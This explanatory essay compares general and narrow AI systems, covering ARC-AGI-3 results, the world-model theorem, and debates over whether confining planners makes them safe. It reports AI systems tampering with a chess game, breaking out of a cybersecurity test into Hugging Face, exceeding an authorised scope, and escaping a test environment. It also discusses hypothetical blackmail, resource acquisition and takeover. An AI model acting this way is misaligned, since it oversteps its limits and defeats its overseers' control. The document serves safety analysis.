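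The formula also does not account for how an agent acquired its skill. An agent whose programmer built in solutions to a thousand environments would score about as well on them as one that quickly worked out the solutions. In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, proposed a definition that treats the two differently. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

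By Chollet's definition, the chess knowledge that programmers wrote into the 2016 Stockfish does not count toward the program's intelligence. AlphaZero's training procedure did acquire skill, but it played 44 million games of chess to do so. A person who played twenty games a day for fifty years would play 365,000, less than a hundredth as many. The finished AlphaZero network acquires no skill, because its parameters are fixed.

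In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that human intelligence isn't general either. They argue that evolution has specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that people don't notice their own blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and that he is bad at it compared with computers.

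Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method works best on every problem. They add that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a good argument against a definition that counts all tasks equally, but Legg and Hutter give simple environments so much weight that a limited number of them determine almost all of the total.

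Goldfeder and colleagues are right that generality is a matter of degree, but Magnus Carlsen could still learn draughts from a friend's explanation, which the chess engine Stockfish couldn't do. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves propose judging AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure of intelligence.

### Why a general agent needs a forward model

MuZero's designers gave it a component that predicts the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must learn to predict its environment, even if it was trained only to respond well to each situation.

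Their environment is like the domain defined earlier, with states, actions and a transition rule, but without an objective. They assume that:

- it has finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent observes the whole state.

The objective comes separately, as an instruction. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either on the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of goals in it is called its depth *n*. Two sequences can be joined by "or". In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

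The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

*P*(success with this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · *P*(success with the best policy)

This has to hold for every goal up to depth *n*. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The proof has the agent choose between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and an observer wants to learn that probability by watching the agent. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent must press either a red button, which commits it to the door opening at most 40 times, or a green button, which commits it to more than 40. If the true probability is 0.3, red succeeds about 99% of the time and green about 1%, so an agent that satisfies the regret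 bound has to press red. If the choice is repeated with other numbers in place of 40, a good agent will switch from green to red at around 30. The observer can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices alone.

If the agent is allowed some failures, it may press the wrong button when the two chances are similar, which blurs the switching point. Longer sequences reduce the blur. Richens and colleagues show that the error in estimating a transition probability *P* is at most

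√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.075 when *n* = 101 and 0.0075 when *n* = 10,001. At the greater depth, the probability can be estimated to within about 0.022 even from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. So an agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must contain accurate information about what its actions do, even if it often fails.

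Success at a single fixed goal doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose an agent's only goal is to open a door with one press of a button. It will press the green button if green works 90% of the time and the other button works 20%, but also if the figures are 51% and 50%. An observer can learn from this choice which button is better, but almost nothing about how well either works. Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that when agents pursue only immediate outcomes, even perfect choices across many such goals need not reveal any of the transition probabilities.

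A chess engine has one goal, to win. Nobody can instruct Stockfish to capture both knights or else get its queen to h8, so nobody can ask it the series of questions the proof requires. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a strong chess network contains a forward model, though such a network may still have one. Programmers wrote Stockfish's model, and Leela's network seems to have learned some look-ahead.

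The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can plan outside the domain in which it is competent, because it only requires the agent to achieve a range of goals in one unchanging environment. A program that could achieve every possible arrangement of chess pieces would need an accurate model of chess, but it could still have no model of the room where the game is played.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose the pressure in a tank and the needle on its gauge always move together. An agent can predict both, and pursue goals about either, without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody bends the needle, that agent may wrongly conclude that the pressure has changed. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in earlier work that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have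 learned a causal model.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound across all goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that an agent's average competence can be enough for the method to work, at least in an environment this small.

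Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's choices can contain this information without the agent ever using it to plan. Their proof also requires the agent to see the whole state, which hardly any real-world agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state.

The theorem also limits general learners. If nobody can learn how some domain works, perhaps because it is too unpredictable, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks there. A general learner that can't model its customers will struggle to run a company for the same reason that AlphaZero would.

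### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions. At each step, the system receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no previous knowledge solved all 135 environments.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs. For each level it completes, it gets

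min(1, (human actions / system's actions)²)

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 scores 1% for the level, and being faster than the player earns nothing extra. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions that change the game count. This penalises a system that tries everything until something works.

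| Date (2026) | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, as first reported | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The organisers planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as the human player. A completed level would then be worth at least 4%, so the first score in the table means that the model completed almost no levels. The last score has several possible explanations, since a system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the human player, or if it played some levels perfectly and failed the rest.

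Earlier models often noticed what an action did but misunderstood the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" as one of three common failures. For example, a model might correctly see that pressing a key turns a block but wrongly conclude that the aim is to line up the blocks.

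No programmer had supplied GPT-6 Astra with a forward model for the games in ARC-AGI-3, so it had to build one from its own observations before it could plan well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

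### What changes between 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test on the same day. The two results came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its actions and manages its memory. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using previous work.

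The adapter made more difference to Astra's score than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. In cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

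OpenAI had already argued that the official setup held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gets much further when it keeps its past reasoning and condenses old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison may not be fair, because the two scores may come from different sets of games. OpenAI called the improvement a tripling, which fits a rise from Sol's 13.3% on the public games better than a rise from 7.8%, which would be nearly fivefold. Opus 5's 30.2% comes from a set that isn't fully public.

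Chollet considers it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The adapter seems acceptable by that standard, because it stores the model's work without supplying knowledge of the games. The 99.9% is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can do with a good memory. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

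Harnesses built for particular games can make a model look more general than it is. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-built harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had adapted the system to the first game, much as Deep Blue's programmers had adapted theirs to chess.

The Schema harness is harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The method isn't tied to one game. But their 99% isn't comparable with ARC Prize's verified scores, because the researchers reported the scores themselves, used public games, and whenever a run scored below 80, tried again with another model or setting and kept the better result.

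Models could also have improved by training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although the test can't show what Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning.

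The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out more than five months after the benchmark. If its training included many games like these, the result is still impressive, since no chess engine could learn even one of them by playing it for a few minutes, but the result would be weaker evidence about domains that look nothing like grid puzzles.

### An agent that writes its own rulebook

A much smaller model can also work out rules by playing. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent around a language model with four billion parameters and had it play Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. They gave it the list of actions but no rules, and rewarded it only for winning.

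During a game, the agent predicts in words what each available action would lead to and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Between games, it reviews what happened and revises a list of the game's rules and a playbook of advice. The list of rules is a forward model that people can read, unlike MuZero's hidden states. The researchers also used results from the games to train the agent's parameters.

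The agent's success rate peaked at 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. A model that received the true Minesweeper rules, but no training, won only 26% of the time. Only the agent had practice, so this gap doesn't show that discovering rules is better than being told them. In a more informative comparison within Minesweeper, Wang and colleagues removed the step that writes down the rules, and the agent hardly improved.

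The agent is described as starting with no prior knowledge. Its rulebook did start empty, but the language model had presumably read about all three games during pretraining and may have recognised them. ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this problem by using unfamiliar games.

### What generality costs

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system can usually improve more by concentrating on a narrow task than by spreading its capacity over unrelated ones. In chess, language models that choose their own moves are still much weaker than Stockfish, a specialized chess engine.

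Speed is part of the reason. If a language model writes 100 words a second and needs 20 words to consider a position, it would consider five positions a second, about a hundred-millionth of Stockfish's rate on the best hardware. Better judgment can make up for some of that difference. AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish while examining about 900 times fewer positions, though that is a far smaller gap.

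When a game waits for the player, thinking longer may save money. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at the medium one. With more thought before each action, it needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model, and it scored 24 points higher.

Many real tasks keep changing while a model works out its answer. In the tests without pauses that Luo and colleagues report, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about two-thirds of its score because the world had changed by the time its answer arrived. A small network trained for one game can respond almost immediately, as MuZero's did when it played Atari games without search.

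A general model can overcome much of its disadvantage in chess by running Stockfish and copying its moves. It would then play as well as the engine and could still do other tasks, such as booking a flight. Whether this counts as doing the task depends on what the person who set it wanted.

### When instructions replace the engine's boundary

Suppose somebody asks a language model to win a chess game against another program, on a computer whose command line the model can use. The model can represent the pieces and the rules, but it also learned about files, programs and people during pretraining, and its plans can include all of them.

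| Way to win | Why Stockfish can't choose it | What can rule it out for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Get moves from another engine | It has no action for starting a program | An instruction to play without help, or no access to an engine |
| Change the stored position | Its model contains no files | Permission to read the file but not edit it |
| Stop the opponent's program | Its model contains no running programs | Running the opponent on a separate machine |
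| Talk a human opponent into resigning | It can't write messages | An instruction, or no way to send messages |

Stockfish's developers didn't have to think of any of these. For a general learner, somebody has to anticipate each one or rely on the model to infer that it isn't allowed.

A permission removes an action, so it works whatever the model's goal, provided that the software enforcing it has no flaws, while an instruction leaves the action available and works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Permissions aren't enough on their own, because the same action may be fine in one task and wrong in another. For example, a programming assistant needs to edit files, and an assistant that negotiates prices needs to persuade people.

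More planning ability helps Stockfish find better chess moves, but it may help a general learner find a way around a restriction that its operators thought was complete. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the bounds of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

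Informed by that incident, OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test around a kind of failure it already knew about and ran it on its own models. A model can pass such a test and still exceed its bounds in a situation the designers didn't think of.

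## Does confining a planner to a narrow domain make it safe, and what does it cost?

Most people who worry about advanced AI accept that today's chess engines are harmless. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used this point to test a general argument that powerful plans are dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, presents the argument using the example of curing cancer.

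Most possible plans for curing cancer involve forecasting consequences, working around obstacles and acquiring resources, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because a plan has to meet only a few conditions to be effective but a great many detailed ones to respect what people value. A search that looks only for effective plans will therefore probably return a harmful one. Having the AI only write the plan down doesn't help much, because people would still have to recognise the harm and might have to reject an enormous number of plans before they found a good one.

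In a comment on the post, Ngo tried the same argument on nine tasks.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| A. Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| B. Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
| C. Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers | Probably fails |
| D. Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| E. Cure cancer | Open |
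| F. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G. Take over the USA | Open |
| H. Solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) | Open |
| I. Take over the galaxy | Works, at least for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure each time, so Ngo asked what makes cancer different from chess. To cure cancer, people need a lot of agency, which he roughly defines as having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. But people are bad at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us so easily at chess. Perhaps a less agentic system could beat us at cancer research too.

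One commenter thought the argument might work even for chess. Suppose somebody asks a powerful general AI for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. Good moves may not be enough, because the person playing them could have a heart attack or ignore the advice. So the AI suggests asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, which he takes as a threat to expose his affair, and he loses on purpose.

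Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI might do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he was asking how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be. Chess didn't require much agency. Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching chess positions, and it could consider only chess moves, not actions such as blackmail. The cancer argument starts from every possible plan, so a lot depends on whether anyone can restrict the options for cancer in the same way.

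### Difficulty and contact with the world

One commenter guessed that a system can do a task safely if the task is easy enough or isolated enough from the real world. Chess is both easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments, so it probably requires a dangerous system.

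This fits most people's intuitions about Ngo's list, but it doesn't show where the danger begins. One commenter asked in reply why the line shouldn't fall at tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard. The name of a task doesn't determine its domain either. Another commenter said that a special-purpose program might create a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. If the company has to make a real product in a competitive industry, the program needs to outwit people, and the commenter thought only a dangerous program could do that.

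Another suggestion was to compare solving the problem directly with gaining power first. Suppose a cure would take 20 years with the resources at hand, but an AI could acquire more laboratories in two years and then finish in three. A planner able to compare these options would acquire the laboratories first. If it had enough laboratories from the start, it would no longer have this reason to acquire more. Stockfish can't acquire anything, so it never makes this comparison.

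### Checking every output in advance

A chess move is also easy to inspect. In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, the commenter from MIRI argued that if a system has very few possible outputs, people can generate them all and check whether any could kill everyone. AlphaZero has 4,672 encoded moves, so checking them at one per second would take 78 minutes. The commenter thought the method could also work for sets several orders of magnitude larger, but not for a general system, which has far too many possible outputs to check by hand in every setting.

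When a system has few possible outputs, a person can check each one, but some may still be dangerous. If a system that can only answer "launch" or "don't launch" is connected to a missile, one of its two answers would cause a disaster. The person checking has to know what each output will cause, which depends on what the system is connected to. This is easy for a chess engine that only displays its moves on a screen.

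### Narrow training

The post about chess bots puts more weight on narrow training, because a program scored only on chess has had no training pressure to develop skills or preferences about anything else.

Yudkowsky doubts that training can confine a system's abilities so neatly. In an online debate with Ngo in September 2021, he argued that a system trained to drive red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue cars too, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thinks people underestimate how much science and taking over the world have in common. His main example is humans, whose ancestors were selected for things like making hand axes and outwitting each other, and who later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants.

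Ngo answered that human evolution had some unusual features. Genes pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world almost from scratch, which favours general learning ability. Our ancestors also had to survive and compete for status in groups, while an AI could spend its whole training on mathematics.

Experiments on transfer give different results for different kinds of system. AlphaZero's skill at chess doesn't transfer to other domains, but language models improved at mathematics after practising simple games. Training a model further on a narrow task doesn't confine it to that domain if it already knows about people and computers.

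### Danger in the work itself

Yudkowsky also argued that sufficiently powerful work is dangerous whatever kind of system does it. Ngo had suggested an AI that writes plans for people to read but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked what difference it makes whether an AI that designs tiny machines sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email. If the readers can't tell what a sequence will do, their involvement adds little besides delay.

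Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer. But if somebody gave the planner a description of the actual world as its hypothetical, it would produce a plan for the actual world, even though the planner itself had not changed. This objection doesn't apply to Stockfish, because it accepts only chess positions as input.

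Yudkowsky's standard for useful work is unusually high. He was looking for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Even a cure for cancer wouldn't qualify. In a later exchange, he discussed Ngo's hope that limited systems could help with alignment research with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the debate. Yudkowsky replied that asking weak, safe systems to do "world-savingly strong tasks" is like asking for water that isn't wet. This doesn't rule out safe systems that do valuable but less drastic work, although he also thought that profitable tasks in general were much more worrying than proving theorems.

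Ngo replied that a system might be far better at science than at gaining power. Evolution did very little to fit human brains for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He doesn't expect such a system to be narrow by today's standards. He accepts that systems will eventually be so capable that they could take over even if that isn't what they are best at, but he hopes the first systems able to do the most important work will come before that point.

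An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how much a system can attend to is a sensible precaution, but recalled a language model that trained on roughly 380 tokens at a time and then handled about 4,000. Also, if a system loses track only because nobody has trained it on longer tasks, a company that wants it to work for a month has a strong reason to provide that training.

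Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much harmful planning a system could do and still be safe. Ngo asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the scientific problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that a system for designing tiny machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought.

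### A theorem prover

A prover such as AlphaProof is about as isolated from the world as a chess engine, even when its problems are extremely hard. Its possible outputs are too numerous to list in advance, since there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols, but Lean can check whichever proof it writes. This check establishes that a proof is valid, not that it is safe, but if only Lean reads the file, little could go wrong. The main exception would be a flaw in Lean that the prover learned to exploit during training.

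A theorem prover's safety depends on how people build it. The MIRI commenter guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe, even under heavy optimisation, but could imagine ways of building one that might generalise dangerously. A network trained only on formal statements is closer to AlphaZero than a language model trained on Internet text and then on proofs would be.

Yudkowsky wasn't very worried about this case either. He thought a system could plausibly prove something like the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a deep search. If a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that, but he doesn't know of a theorem whose proof would.

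One proposal, from the post about chess bots, is to use a prover to work out how to align more general systems. Somebody would first have to write down, in a formal language, what it means for an AI to do what people want. People also had to translate Olympiad problems for AlphaProof, but they knew what those problems meant. With alignment, finding the right statement may be most of the work.

### A system that designs medicines

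Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed three reasons why science is harder to make safe than theorem proving. People have to read and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires modeling it. In many kinds of science, the system also has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects.

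How far these apply to medicine depends on what the system does. Suppose one system uses a fixed set of laboratory results to predict which molecules will attach to a certain protein. It needs no model of doctors, companies or its own computer, and it doesn't choose any experiments. Yudkowsky called this kind of science, in which the AI has no part in producing the data, more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science. A second system is assigned to cure a cancer. It orders materials, runs tests, recruits patients and revises its plans, so its domain includes everyone who could help or obstruct it.

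The smaller system passes the tests of entanglement and narrow training almost as well as a chess engine, but its outputs are much harder to check. With 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from, there are about 10 trillion possible chains of ten. Checking them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years, and each check would take far longer than a second, because finding out whether a molecule harms people requires laboratory work and eventually trials. Researchers can test the few candidates the system recommends, as they already do with new medicines, but they have no tool like Lean that can immediately check whether one is safe.

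People can also misuse the output of a medicine-designing system, however narrow the system is. If it lowers a molecule's score for being predicted to be poisonous, a user could reverse the sign of that term and make it search for poisons. The same change to a chess engine would only make it choose losing moves. Neither system has a plan to hurt anyone, but somebody can make the molecules and use them. Ngo himself rejected the idea that people would act only on a narrow system's good suggestions. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy the world.

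### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "agency". Ngo uses it to mean something close to being relatively good at taking over the world, so less agentic systems are relatively worse at that by definition. Whether training a system for science also makes it good at gaining power is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky calls anything that outputs plans "consequentialist", since a plan is a route to an outcome. That includes chess engines, so being consequentialist in this sense doesn't separate dangerous planners from harmless ones. People also use "safe" in two senses, to mean either that a system is safe if nobody misuses it or that it is safe no matter who has it. The medicine designer could easily be safe in only the first sense.

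Whether scientific skill and skill at gaining power develop together is an empirical question. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward an AI engineer would get from modelling people, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that natural selection never rewarded anyone for nuclear power, so we may not be able to predict from rewards which skills will appear. Researchers could avoid that problem by measuring the skills directly. They could train a series of AI systems that are increasingly good at designing medicines, then test each one on persuasion and on long-term planning outside chemistry. It would support Ngo if those scores stayed flat while the designs improved, and Yudkowsky if they rose together.

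Shah and Yudkowsky also disagree about how suddenly powerful planning would emerge, which such a series could show. Shah expects shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amount to it, and thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. Shah is more optimistic partly because he thinks an imperfect precaution can still raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible. For example, if an AI only states its plans, a plan that kills everyone has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice what it does. Researchers could test how often people miss a harmful step in a plan, at least for small harms. Nobody can safely test the far end of Ngo's list, so the results would have to come from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky could reasonably doubt that they hold for much stronger ones.

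### Tools that only give advice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative to building agents. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but, he says, has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It shows the user a route, and the user does the driving.

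Google Maps is both narrow and passive, and the tool AI proposal relies mainly on its being passive. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, the term usually refers to a general intelligence that people use as a tool. Such a system could represent almost anything and would be limited only in what it does with its answers.

*Tools want to become agents* objects that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with their resources, one of those resources is the AI itself. The AI may be better at the job than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Google Maps could never recommend this, because it compares only routes. The objection gets stronger as the tool's domain gets wider.

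Somebody can also turn a tool into an agent on purpose. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone able to build well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build agents that misbehave, with or without tools as components. But it also says this is hardly an argument against tools in particular, since the danger seems to exist with every approach.

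### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals and proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform some task. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) summarises each service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A service can be superhuman at its task. In cancer research, one service might read the medical literature, another might predict how molecules behave, and a third might schedule trials.

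The collection can be general even though each part is narrow. Drexler also allows for agents. A wiki entry that Pablo (2022) edited quotes him as calling them a "class of service-providing products", which people could build if they wanted to but wouldn't need for progress.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. One difficulty is that if people connect a service that sets goals to one that makes plans and another that carries them out, the combined system may behave like the single agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Each service would still be bounded, so checking them separately could miss the problem. People could keep the connections few and inspect what passes through them, but they would have to give up the convenience of letting the system run by itself.

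### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of general AI that exceeds human ability and acts by itself. He judges systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems that are strong in only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo (intelligence). He considers systems that are strong in two riskier and thinks they need more management, and he would stop companies from building systems that are very strong in all three.

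His proposal includes hard limits on the computing power used to train or run a model. It would also make developers of systems that combined the three properties strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to show that the developer was at fault. Companies could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, which would give them a financial reason to build tools.

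Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. Another difficulty is that some narrow tasks require broad knowledge. To drive a car reliably enough, for example, a system has to understand a great deal about the real world.

He claims only that tools aren't inherently unsafe, not that they are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He thinks an expert virology system should get extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. He also worries that AI could do the work of the chemists somebody would now have to hire to make a chemical weapon. His three properties are better for identifying systems that might escape people's control than systems that people might misuse.

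### The price of staying narrow

Aguirre thinks we might lose "surprisingly little" by relying on AI tools. Doctors and scientists could use them to speed up their own work, and some of the best systems are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI, expects agents to outcompete tool AIs. A system that needs a person to approve every action can work only as fast as that person. If a business makes 1,000 decisions a day, approving them at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. Gwern also argues that agency helps a system learn, because an agent can choose which data to collect, what to calculate and which outside software to use.

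People can test task by task whether agents have an advantage over narrower systems. Narrow systems are still better at chess, and language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without taking actions. Agents have a clearer advantage when each result affects what to try next, as in a long series of experiments.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies are building agents because users want them, and that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Stockfish is an exception, since it has become far stronger over the years without any sign of interest in the world outside chess. The supplement's examples are general models, such as OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were general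 too. These cases are evidence about how hard it is to confine general systems, but not much evidence about narrow ones.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much economic growth the world would give up by limiting AI to a tool. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and people can copy it as needed. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, the agent economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median was 2.6 points, because some simulations with explosive growth raised the average. A steady lead of 2.6 points would make the agent economy about 1.7 times as large as the tool economy after 20 years, whereas the report's average is about 3.6 times. The tool economy grew faster in roughly 2% of the simulations.

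Sytsma points out that the direction of this result is unsurprising, because his model assumes that the number of people limits growth in Tool World and that agents remove this limit. It also assumes that agents are safe and society adapts to them without major costs, so the figures are an upper bound on what agents could add. The figures don't apply to every narrow system, since people in Tool World can build as many as they like.

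He estimates that to make up for the lost growth, staying with tools until 2045 would have to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's current annual output. If an AI catastrophe would cost 30 years of that output, tools would have to reduce the chance of one by about 4 to 9 percentage points.
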